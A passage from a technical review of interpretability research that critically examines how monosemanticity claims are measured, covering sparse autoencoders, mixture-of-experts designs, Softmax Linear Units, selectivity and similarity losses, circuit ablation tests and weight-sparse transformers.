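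The essay describes the hand check as a small sample that supports the automated scores. The hand check ranks the methods in the same order as the scores do, but the same person designed the experiment and rated the neurons, and the essay doesn't mention hiding which model each neuron came from. With samples this small, reclassifying two or three borderline neurons would change the order.

### Sparser SAEs with larger errors

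The author also fitted SAEs to the finished models. The SAEs for TopK needed fewer active features per input but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The author found this puzzling, since clearer activations ought to be easier to reconstruct, and suggested that the features may still be entangled.

Using fewer active features usually increases the error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the two models' SAEs may differ only because they are at different points on the same trade-off. An evaluator can check this by fitting several SAEs to each model and comparing their errors at the same number of active features.

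The size of the activations also affects the error. The essay uses mean squared error, which quadruples if every activation and its reconstruction double, even though the reconstruction is equally good relative to the original. Suppose the ordinary model's activations have a variance of 1 and the SAE's error is 0.10, while the TopK model's have a variance of 2 and an error of 0.15. The TopK error is then 7.5% of the variance, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. The essay doesn't say whether the author divided the errors by the variance. Until that is clear, the larger error is not good evidence of hidden entanglement.

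### When the measures disagree

Measures often disagree, even in larger experiments. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three SAE designs using four scores and found that the highest-rated design often depended on the score. For Pythia-160M, the largest difference between two designs was 0.44 standard deviations on one score, but the same pair differed by only 0.01 on another.

An evaluator who picks a measure after seeing the results can make almost any method look successful. It is safer to name the main measure in advance and report the others alongside it.

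### Two mixtures of experts

Yang and colleagues built MoE-X, a mixture of experts designed to have many neurons of which few are active. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, had a similar aim but used far more and smaller experts. The two groups chose different baselines and measures:

| | MoE-X | Monet |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 8, with 2 active at a time | 262,144 |
| Size match with ordinary model | Parameters active per input, in the chess tests only | Total parameters, to within about 10% |
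| Unit under test | Single neuron | Whole expert |
| Main evidence | Chess facts that neurons detect, and descriptions of neurons | Accuracy lost after removing experts |

In chess, the moves determine where every piece is, so Yang and colleagues could compare neurons with the actual board. There are 768 possible facts of the form "a white knight is on this square" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares). To compute *coverage*, they find the neuron that best detects each fact and average the F1 scores. *Reconstruction* measures how well the whole board can be recovered using only neurons that detect a fact with at least 95% precision.

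| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary model, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Switch Transformer, a standard mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained ordinary model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The paper mainly compares the MoE-X model in the last row with the ordinary model in the first, but that MoE-X model had more training because its experts began as copies of an ordinary model that had already finished training. A fairer comparison, with an ordinary model that also trained for longer, reduces the advantage from 0.072 to 0.051 in coverage and from 0.232 to 0.166 in reconstruction. Extra training therefore explains more than a quarter of the apparent gain. In another fairer comparison, MoE-X trained from scratch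 beats the ordinary model trained for the same number of steps by 0.042 in coverage and 0.049 in reconstruction.

Coverage may also favour MoE-X because the score for each fact comes from its best neuron. The two models have the same number of active neurons, but MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in the layer and the ordinary model has 4,096. Having more candidates helps someone looking for a knight detector, but it doesn't show that a typical neuron is clearer. Scoring a random 4,096 of the MoE-X neurons would separate the effect of more candidates from the effect of clearer neurons.

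The features that distinguish MoE-X from a standard mixture of experts have mixed effects. Replacing the standard mixture's activation function with ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but slightly lowered coverage, from 0.424 to 0.418. In an ordinary model, ReLU lowered both scores. Adding a router that favors experts with few active neurons then raised MoE-X's reconstruction to 0.840 and its coverage to 0.428. The results have no error bars, so the small differences in coverage may be noise.

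In the language tests, the small MoE-X had lower perplexity than the ordinary GPT-2 (19.4 against 22.8), but it also used more parameters per input (180 million against 124 million), so the models weren't compared at equal compute. The researchers also scored descriptions of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons by detection, and the small MoE-X only matched an SAE fitted to the small GPT-2. A larger version of MoE-X, with 555 million active parameters, did better than the SAE.

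### Why Monet does well on one test and badly on another

Park and colleagues trained ordinary LLaMA-style models on the same 100 billion tokens as Monet. Monet's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was slightly lower at every size. At about 1.4 billion parameters, the better version of Monet scored 0.478 and the ordinary model scored 0.484. The comparison of capability is careful, but the evidence on interpretability is less direct because the paper has no polysemanticity score.

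Park and colleagues assigned an expert in their model, Monet, to a subject such as biology if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. They then removed the experts for one subject at a time and tested the model on all 14 subjects. On average across their published results, Monet's accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points in the target subject and 0.2 in the others. When they removed neurons from the ordinary model, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points in the target subject and 1.1 in the others. Monet's experts therefore seem better separated by subject than the ordinary model's neurons.

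The experiment removed, on average, 2.2% of Monet's experts and 6% of the ordinary model's neurons. If the damage to other subjects grows in proportion to the share removed, Monet would lose about 0.5 points at 6%, still less than half of the ordinary model's loss. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each Monet expert combines one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. Removing an expert disables that combination but leaves its weights available to other experts. A fairer test would remove units from each model until accuracy in the target subject had fallen by the same amount in both.

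Some of the individual results are also very noisy. The engineering test has only 145 questions, and removing the "engineering" neurons from the ordinary model raised its accuracy by 2.1 points, or three questions. Monet scored 28% in computer science before any removal, where guessing would score 25%, so it had little knowledge of the subject to remove.

An expert that specialises in biology could still respond to many unrelated things within biology, so specialisation doesn't show that an expert has one meaning. Park and colleagues use selected examples to support the stronger claim that experts do have one meaning. They label one expert "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten strongest tokens are "Water", mostly in the names of regional water agencies. Blind ratings of a random sample of experts would be more convincing.

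Yang and colleagues scored Monet below an ordinary model on chess, and suggested that its experts can't act independently because they share parts of the routing. The chess models were small, and MoE-X started from a trained model. If Monet started from random weights, it is fairer to compare it with MoE-X trained from scratch, which still scored higher than Monet on both measures. The chess test scored individual neurons, while Park and colleagues make their claim about whole experts, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other. Neither shows that a typical Monet expert has a single meaning. *Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on a newer design that builds on Monet, lists monosemantic units among the design's unmet goals.

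### Standard mixtures of experts

More recent evidence comes from models that were not designed to be interpretable. *The Expert Strikes Back* compares standard mixtures of experts with ordinary language models, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and natural language. For each concept, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If one neuron does nearly as well as many, that neuron is largely dedicated to the concept. Single neurons often came close to the best score in the mixtures of experts but did much worse in the ordinary models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

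The researchers matched most pairs by the number of parameters active per token. To check whether total size explained the difference, they compared OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses 1 billion per token, with an ordinary OLMo model that uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still did better, but these were finished models with separate training histories, so the architecture may not be the only difference.

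The method may also favor mixtures of experts. For each concept, the researchers used the best layer of the ordinary model but the best expert in any layer of the mixture, so the mixture had many more candidates. If each candidate's score had a random error of 0.03, the best of 32 equally good candidates would score about 0.06 too high, and the best of 1,000 about 0.10 too high.

The researchers also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but a router may send an expert mostly tokens that have it. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that labels every token as having it gets an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 when half do. Unless the researchers balanced the tokens again after routing, a high F1 could reflect the router's selectivity and reveal little about the neuron. Evaluators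 could check by subtracting this baseline for each expert from its neurons' F1 scores, or by testing the neurons on all tokens and counting them as inactive on those the router didn't send to their expert.

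## Checking whether mixed meanings have only moved out of view

A specially trained model can score better than a well-matched baseline and still mix as many meanings. The mixing may have moved somewhere the evaluator didn't measure, such as weak activations, combinations of neurons or another layer. Training may also have improved the score in a trivial way, without making the network easier to understand.

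Dead neurons and neurons that detect only a single token are trivial solutions. Dead neurons lower the average entropy if each counts as 0. Duplicate neurons can also inflate an average. If 20 neurons in a layer score 0.9 for clarity and 80 score 0.3, the average is 0.42. If training turned 40 of the unclear neurons into copies of one clear neuron, the average would rise to 0.66, but researchers couldn't read any new features.

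### Softmax Linear Units

The best-known case of mixing that moved comes from the group that later built the toy models of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave language models an activation function meant to discourage polysemantic neurons. Ordinary activation functions treat each neuron separately, but the softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

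SoLU(*x*)<sub>i</sub> = *x*<sub>i</sub> · *e*<sup>*x*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *e*<sup>*x*<sub>j</sub></sup>,

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the input to neuron *i*. The fraction is close to 1 for a neuron whose input is far above the others, and small when many inputs are similar. Inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) come out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature that activates one neuron therefore keeps its strength, but a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

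To test the effect, some of the researchers rated 60 random neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, typically reading 20 text snippets in which it fired strongly. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, 33% passed in the ordinary model and 42% in the SoLU model. With only 60 neurons from each, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 26 percentage points, so SoLU may not have raised the share at that size.

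With SoLU alone, models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The researchers fixed this by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the standard deviation. The models then performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size. But the raters had looked at activations from before the normalisation, which can undo what SoLU does.

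The table shows two inputs of equal length passing through a layer of eight neurons. It omits the learned scale and offset that usually accompany layer normalisation.

| Feature | Input to the layer | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one neuron | One 4, seven 0s | One 3.55, seven 0s | One 2.65, seven −0.38s |
| Spread over four neurons | Four 2s, four 0s | Four 0.44s, four 0s | Four 1s, four −1s |

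After SoLU, the spread-out feature looks like faint activity that a rater would probably ignore. Normalisation then scales it back up, so that both patterns again have the same length. Features that share neurons can therefore still reach the next layer at full strength, unless a feature with its own neuron is active and dominates the layer.

Elhage and colleagues checked for hidden mixed meanings by comparing inputs at every level of activation, before and after normalisation. Among neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more inputs failed to fit the apparent meaning after normalisation, especially inputs that activated the neuron weakly. One researcher sorted about a thousand inputs for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right" and found the same pattern. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large. The recovery in performance is also circumstantial evidence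 of hidden mixed meanings, though normalisation was originally added to make training easier and may have helped partly for that reason.

One rater, who was stricter than the other two about weak activations, saw a larger benefit from SoLU, with passes rising from about 20% to 60%. We would expect this if SoLU shrinks weak activations where the raters looked. In a later note, the researchers wrote that they had become more pessimistic about their test. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly show only whether it has one meaning when strongly active. They are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour when a method is designed to make strong activations clear.

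### Why sparse neurons can still be polysemantic

Removing superposition completely may not produce neurons with single meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes training models so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They attribute this to language models training on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In a simple example, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. The first two losses in the cross-entropy column below are simple to derive, and the same reasoning gives the squared-error column.

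| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |

If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability among three tokens. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens. The second case has a lower cross-entropy, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

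In this setting, the neuron lowers the loss by exactly the entropy of its on–off state, which is highest when it fires half the time. Polysemantic neurons therefore have a greater advantage when features are rare. With 100 equally common features, a neuron for one of them lowers the loss by 0.056, while a neuron for ten of them lowers it by 0.325. Under squared error, both neurons lower the loss equally, so Bricken and colleagues think SAEs, which train on squared error, can avoid the problem.

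They conclude that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model. The example supports a narrower claim, because it has more features than neurons. With a separate neuron for each feature, the loss could fall to zero without any mixing. The argument also doesn't rule out partial improvements. But it does mean that an evaluator can't conclude that neurons are monosemantic because few are active, or even because superposition has been proven absent.

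### Training directly on class selectivity

Once a score becomes part of the training loss, training may improve the score in ways nobody intended. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos added the class selectivity index to the loss of image classifiers. They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer, then over all layers except the output layer, and multiplied the result by a constant that could be set to reward or penalise selectivity. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

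Penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy. In a ResNet18 trained on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, a moderate penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% at the strongest.

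The index measures selectivity for classes, not features, so these results don't show that monosemantic neurons are harmful. Rewarding a high index would push neurons away from useful features that many classes share, such as vertical edges. Neurons could also mix meanings under this reward, since a neuron that responds equally to a few of many classes still has a high index.

The researchers checked for trivial solutions, in which a neuron could get a high index by staying silent for almost every image and responding weakly to a few. Most neurons were still active for at least 80% of inputs, even after accuracy had clearly fallen. Some networks had more dead neurons under a stronger reward, but the researchers analyzed these further and ruled them out as the cause of the lost accuracy.

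They also checked whether penalised networks had simply moved selectivity from single neurons into combinations of neurons. One test used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks' activations while ignoring rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty only rotated the representation, a penalised network should resemble an ordinary one as closely as it resembles another penalised one. In ResNet18, penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the representation, although this doesn't directly show that selectivity fell.

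In a more direct test, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest possible selectivity. Averaged over the network, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had removed some selectivity rather than just moving it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was nearly the same at every penalty strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect so close to the output layer. Selectivity in those layers could also have moved into combinations of neurons, which an average over the whole network would obscure.

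### Training on similarity

Two other methods put a measure of similarity into the loss of an SAE. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, compares the reasons a neuron fired on different inputs. Instead of adding up a neuron's weighted inputs, Foote keeps them separate and calls the list a neuron embedding:

*e* = *h* ⊙ *w*,

where *h* is the vector the neuron receives, *w* is its weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. For a neuron with weights (1, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both add up to 1. But their embeddings, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, which suggests that the neuron fired for different reasons.

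Clustering these embeddings can reveal meanings that a quick inspection would miss. In one neuron of GPT2-small, examples of a common behaviour outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. About two-thirds of random samples of 20 would contain no examples of the rare behaviour.

The training loss compares the embedding of each input that activates an SAE unit with a running average of the embeddings of earlier inputs that activated it. The penalty is one minus the cosine similarity of the two. Foote tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, fitting an SAE with 512 units to a layer of 64 neurons.

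| Measure | Ordinary SAE | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between a unit's embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Largest distance | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy lost when using the reconstruction | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Units active per input | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Dead units | 23.8% | 3.7% |

Dead units can't explain the smaller distances, because there were fewer dead units. Foote suggests that the units came to represent broader but more consistent features, such as curves near the middle of the image, and tentatively judges them more interpretable. The distances are weak evidence, since the SAE was trained to reduce them.

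The loss can also miss mixed meanings. If a unit reads only one neuron in the layer below, its embeddings have only one nonzero entry and all point the same way, so the distance is zero even if that neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The mixing would then be one layer earlier, where this measure can't detect it. An evaluator could look for this by counting the neurons each unit reads. Foote acknowledges a related limit, that the method doesn't consider features that appear only when several neurons are read together.

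Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, trained on the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are. Comparing every pair of images would be too slow during training, but they showed that running totals give exactly the same answer:

MS = (‖Σ *ã*<sub>i</sub>*h*<sub>i</sub>‖² − Σ *ã*<sub>i</sub>²) / ((Σ *ã*<sub>i</sub>)² − Σ *ã*<sub>i</sub>²),

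where *ã*<sub>i</sub> is the rescaled activation on image *i* and *h*<sub>i</sub> is the image's embedding, scaled to length 1. For 65,536 images, this cut the time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

They also measured class purity, which wasn't part of the loss. Class purity is the share of the images activating a unit that come from the unit's most common class. The table shows ImageNet results for four SAE designs fitted to CLIP, before and after adding the new loss.

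| SAE design | MonoSemanticity score | Class purity |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| JumpReLU | 0.464 → 0.568 | 0.208 → 0.446 |
| TopK | 0.469 → 0.550 | 0.159 → 0.251 |
| Ordinary ReLU | 0.456 → 0.550 | 0.002 → 0.007 |

The TopK and ReLU designs finished with the same MonoSemanticity score, but their purity differed by a factor of about 36. The ReLU design's score improved more than TopK's, but its units were active for images from so many classes that purity stayed near zero. Checking only the score used in training would have missed this difference.

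Training can also raise purity just by making units fire for fewer images. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a unit that fires for 500 images can't have a purity above 0.1.

This matters for the second experiment by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, in which they fine-tuned image classifiers with the same loss. At first the classifiers overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so the researchers added a linear layer before the output and applied the loss there. In one example, they compared the neurons that ranked tenth by the score with and without the loss. The neuron from the model with the loss fired for 73 images, and the one from the model without it fired for 2,837. They present this as a sign that the neuron had become more focused, but a neuron that recognised only a small part of its concept would also fire for few images. Measuring recall,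 the share of the concept's images that activate the neuron, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Whether to inhibit or encourage monosemantic neurons

If monosemantic neurons made networks perform worse, training would tend to bring mixed meanings back wherever it could. Two groups reached opposite conclusions about this. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang and colleagues argue for inhibiting monosemantic neurons. They removed a French-detecting neuron from models of different sizes and found that the loss on French text rose less in larger models. They hypothesised that large models perform better partly because they rely less on monosemantic neurons. But a larger model may also have several neurons for French, so that losing one matters less.

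Their measure for finding such neurons is

*φ* = (*z* − *z̄*)² / *S*²,

where *z* is the current activation and *z̄* and *S*² are the neuron's average and variance on earlier inputs. In each batch, they took the neuron with the highest value and replaced its activation with its average. They also reversed the training signal to that neuron, so that its own output would move towards the average. By their analysis, the replacement without the reversal either leaves the neuron as it was or pushes it further from the average.

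The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. On ImageNet, three model sizes each improved by 0.2 points or less without tuning. In the largest, an update lowered *φ* by an average of 0.013%, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training, which the researchers attribute to a low learning rate.

It is doubtful that these gains came from reducing monosemanticity, since *φ*, like kurtosis, can't distinguish one rare meaning from several. In the middle-sized image model, both versions without the reversal also matched the full method's 83.4%, even though the researchers found that those versions increased *φ* in the largest model. Occasionally removing a strong activation may simply discourage the network from relying too much on one neuron, as dropout does.

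In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view. Using a measure based on each neuron's weights and bias, they found no consistent relation between monosemanticity and model size. GPT-2 large scored higher than the smaller GPT-2 medium, but GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is larger than either, scored lower than both. They then studied direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This training increased decorrelation, which they define as one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs.

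Adding a penalty that further increased decorrelation also improved the results. On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of Llama 2 responses that GPT-3.5 rated acceptable rose from 44% to 56%. The gains were smaller for Llama 3, where an ordinary activation penalty did slightly better on the same test (58% against 57%).

Decorrelation between inputs can't establish that neurons are monosemantic, because rotating a layer's activations can make every neuron mix several features without changing any cosine similarity. Decorrelation between neurons is a different measure, and in the experiment on children's stories it came with more polysemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues also suggest that their gains came from the penalty making the model learn more varied features and so reducing overfitting, which doesn't require monosemantic neurons.

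The two groups therefore changed different properties, and neither measured how many meanings a neuron has. Both could be right that their method helps. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) gives some evidence against a general trade-off, since it found that monosemantic features do better on tests of robustness, including fine-tuning with few examples. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still called the question unsettled. Results from Dravid and colleagues (2026) suggest that it may have no single answer, because in larger models one group of neurons became more selective while the rest became less so.

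### Looking in the places a score leaves out

To find mixed meanings that have moved out of view, an evaluator can measure every layer, including those the training method didn't change, and sample weak activations as well as strong ones. If the design includes a normalisation step, the evaluator should measure before and after it.

The coordinates of the hidden state, also called the residual stream, have no special meaning, so scoring them one at a time is of little use. One option is to fit SAEs of the same size to the hidden states of the specially trained model and the baseline, then compare how many features are active at the same relative error. If the specially trained model has clearer neurons but its hidden state requires more active features, some of the mixing may have moved there.

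For combinations of neurons, an evaluator can use the same kind of classifiers as *The Expert Strikes Back*, comparing the best single neuron for a concept with the whole layer. These imaginary F1 scores show how to read the results:

| Model | Best neuron | Whole layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0.95 | Several neurons share the concept |
| Special model 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | One neuron now represents most of it |
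| Special model 2 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Several neurons still share it |
| Special model 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | The layer has lost much of it |

The second special model could have a much better average score than the ordinary one if its other neurons had become clearer, or if many were duplicates. Repeating the test for a long list of concepts shows how many of them have their own neuron, and duplicate neurons can't raise that count. A classifier that reads thousands of neurons can fit accidental patterns, so it has to be scored on inputs it wasn't trained on.

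At least one measure should also stay out of training. Leavitt and Morcos did this by confirming their results with a second selectivity measure. A held-out measure is most useful if it has different weaknesses from the one in the loss. For example, if the loss uses the similarity of image embeddings, testing with another embedding model is a fairly weak check, because the two models may group the same images together. Blind human ratings that include weak activations would be a stronger check.

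## Testing whether the network uses the meaning assigned to a neuron

A neuron can respond to exactly one thing and still reveal little about how a network works, because later layers may not use the response, or may use it for something else. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 neurons into six groups by their descriptions, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", then multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked how the model's answer changed. For five groups, this changed the top answer in the way the descriptions suggested. The sixth group's descriptions, about states and statehood, were equally clear, but changing its activations did not change the top answer.

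Scores based on what makes a neuron fire can't detect this difference. Neither can Gupta and Kumar's patch swaps, which measure how the neuron responds to changes in the image. To find out what a neuron does, an evaluator has to change the neuron and observe the effect on the network's output.

### Keeping only the circuit, or removing only the circuit

Most tasks involve several neurons, so researchers usually test a circuit, a small set of units and connections that they think performs a task. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, they ablate everything outside it and check whether the network can still do the task. To test whether it is necessary, they ablate only the circuit and check whether the network fails.

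Arora and colleagues measured both on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so they let *m* be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then computed

Faithfulness = (*m*<sub>kept</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>)

Completeness = (*m*<sub>removed</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>) / (*m*<sub>full</sub> − *m*<sub>none</sub>),

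where the subscripts stand for keeping only the circuit, removing only the circuit, ablating everything, and leaving the model intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit kept and 0.4 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

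Either test can be misleading on its own. If two neurons carry the same signal and either one is enough for the task, each passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test. If the task needs both neurons, the results are reversed.

Removing enough units will hurt performance on almost any task, whatever those units do. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare removing a circuit with removing a random set of units of the same size and kind. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit, divided by the full model's accuracy. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% without the random set and to 35% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

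### Zero and mean ablation

The result also depends on what replaces an ablated activation. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never receive in normal use, so the output may get worse even if the neuron carries no information about the task. Setting it to the mean removes only the variation. But the mean can also be a value the neuron never outputs, such as 5 for a neuron that outputs 10 on half of inputs and 0 on the rest.

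Other rules replace the activation with one copied from a different input or, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes, with a learned optimal constant. Copying from a closely matched prompt can hide part of a circuit. In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues give the example of two prompts that use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so the test misses any units that copy it.

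A circuit that works under one ablation rule may fail under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by copying activations from an altered prompt, then tested them with mean ablation. On one task, accuracy was 0.00 for circuits in two models but 0.92 for a circuit in a third. A claim about a circuit's size therefore holds only for the ablation rule used to find the circuit.

### Smaller circuits in weight-sparse transformers

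Gao and colleagues designed weight-sparse training with circuits in mind. When a neuron has only a few connections, spreading one concept over many channels of the hidden state is hard. The researchers gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept about one in four activations wherever they enforced activation sparsity.

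The model has to choose between two continuations in each of 20 simple Python tasks. In one task, it has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They trained an on–off switch for every node, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a node off fixed it at its average value over the training data. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes.

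On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing the circuits' few nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance, which showed that the nodes were necessary. Making the weights sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed produced smaller circuits and better predictions.

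### How one model closes a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The current token produces a query, and each earlier token produces a key and a value. The head compares the query with the keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then takes a weighted average of the values. The circuit works as follows:

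1. The first MLP layer reads the token that opens the string and produces two signals. One is the "quote detector" mentioned earlier, which responds to either type of mark. The other, the "quote type classifier", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the quote detector as its key. The final token always has a positive query, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark.
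3. The head uses the quote type classifier as its value. It therefore copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

The claim that the query is always positive is a simplification, so Gao and colleagues tested it by fixing the query at a constant. This raised the loss over the whole training distribution by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The explanation therefore leaves out about 18% of the query's effect on the loss.

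One node in the circuit, at the output of the attention head, is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even on the full training distribution. Its highest activations would all come from double-quoted strings, so a score based on the strongest inputs would miss its response to single-quoted ones, and an evaluator might call it a detector for double-quoted strings only.

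### Predicting failures on long lists

A second circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. This average indicates how deeply the list is nested. Another head produces a double closing bracket only if the average exceeds a threshold.

An average is an unreliable count because it also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and its errors closely followed the activation of the channel that carries the average. The researchers also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a code comment would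 raise the average, and used such a comment to make the model put two closing brackets on a flat list.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the circuit predicted failures on inputs that the researchers hadn't used to find it. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Dense models may use the same kind of average, but other methods of tracking brackets could also fail on long inputs, so the shared failure is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

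### What a small circuit leaves unmeasured

Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability. They interpreted circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those tasks because they looked simple. Some nodes had exactly one meaning on the full training distribution, but others did not. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although less than in dense models.

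Even the bracket circuit is less compact than it looks in its diagram. The description above covers six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add 1,217 edges. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing the task.

Simplifying the bracket circuit involved removing some nodes that seemed redundant and strengthening others to compensate. This can hide superposition. Suppose two nodes both encode nesting depth on the bracket task, but one also responds to dates in ordinary text. Treating them as a single node would leave the response to dates out of the description.

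The researchers checked for this on the full training distribution. They replaced one supposedly redundant attention layer's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of an earlier layer's. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. Most of what the layer wrote there was therefore redundant, as they had argued, though the remaining sixth of the effect on loss could include something else.

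They also defend mean ablation, while accepting that it is imperfect. They argue that the unnatural activations it produces should usually hurt performance, so it is more likely to make circuits look too large than too small. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that requires the circuit to work when every node outside it takes values from other, randomly chosen inputs, and their circuits did much worse on it.

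Another limit is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights badly. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls this a "terrible cost" and says that having to train a new model is a downside. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

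Gao and colleagues don't expect to train leading models this way. They suggest studying sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 to learn which circuits to look for elsewhere, or linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. In a first attempt, they trained maps between the two models' activations. They then changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and used the maps to carry the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. A similar experiment with the colon after "while True" had a weaker effect.

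### Circuits that the full model does not use

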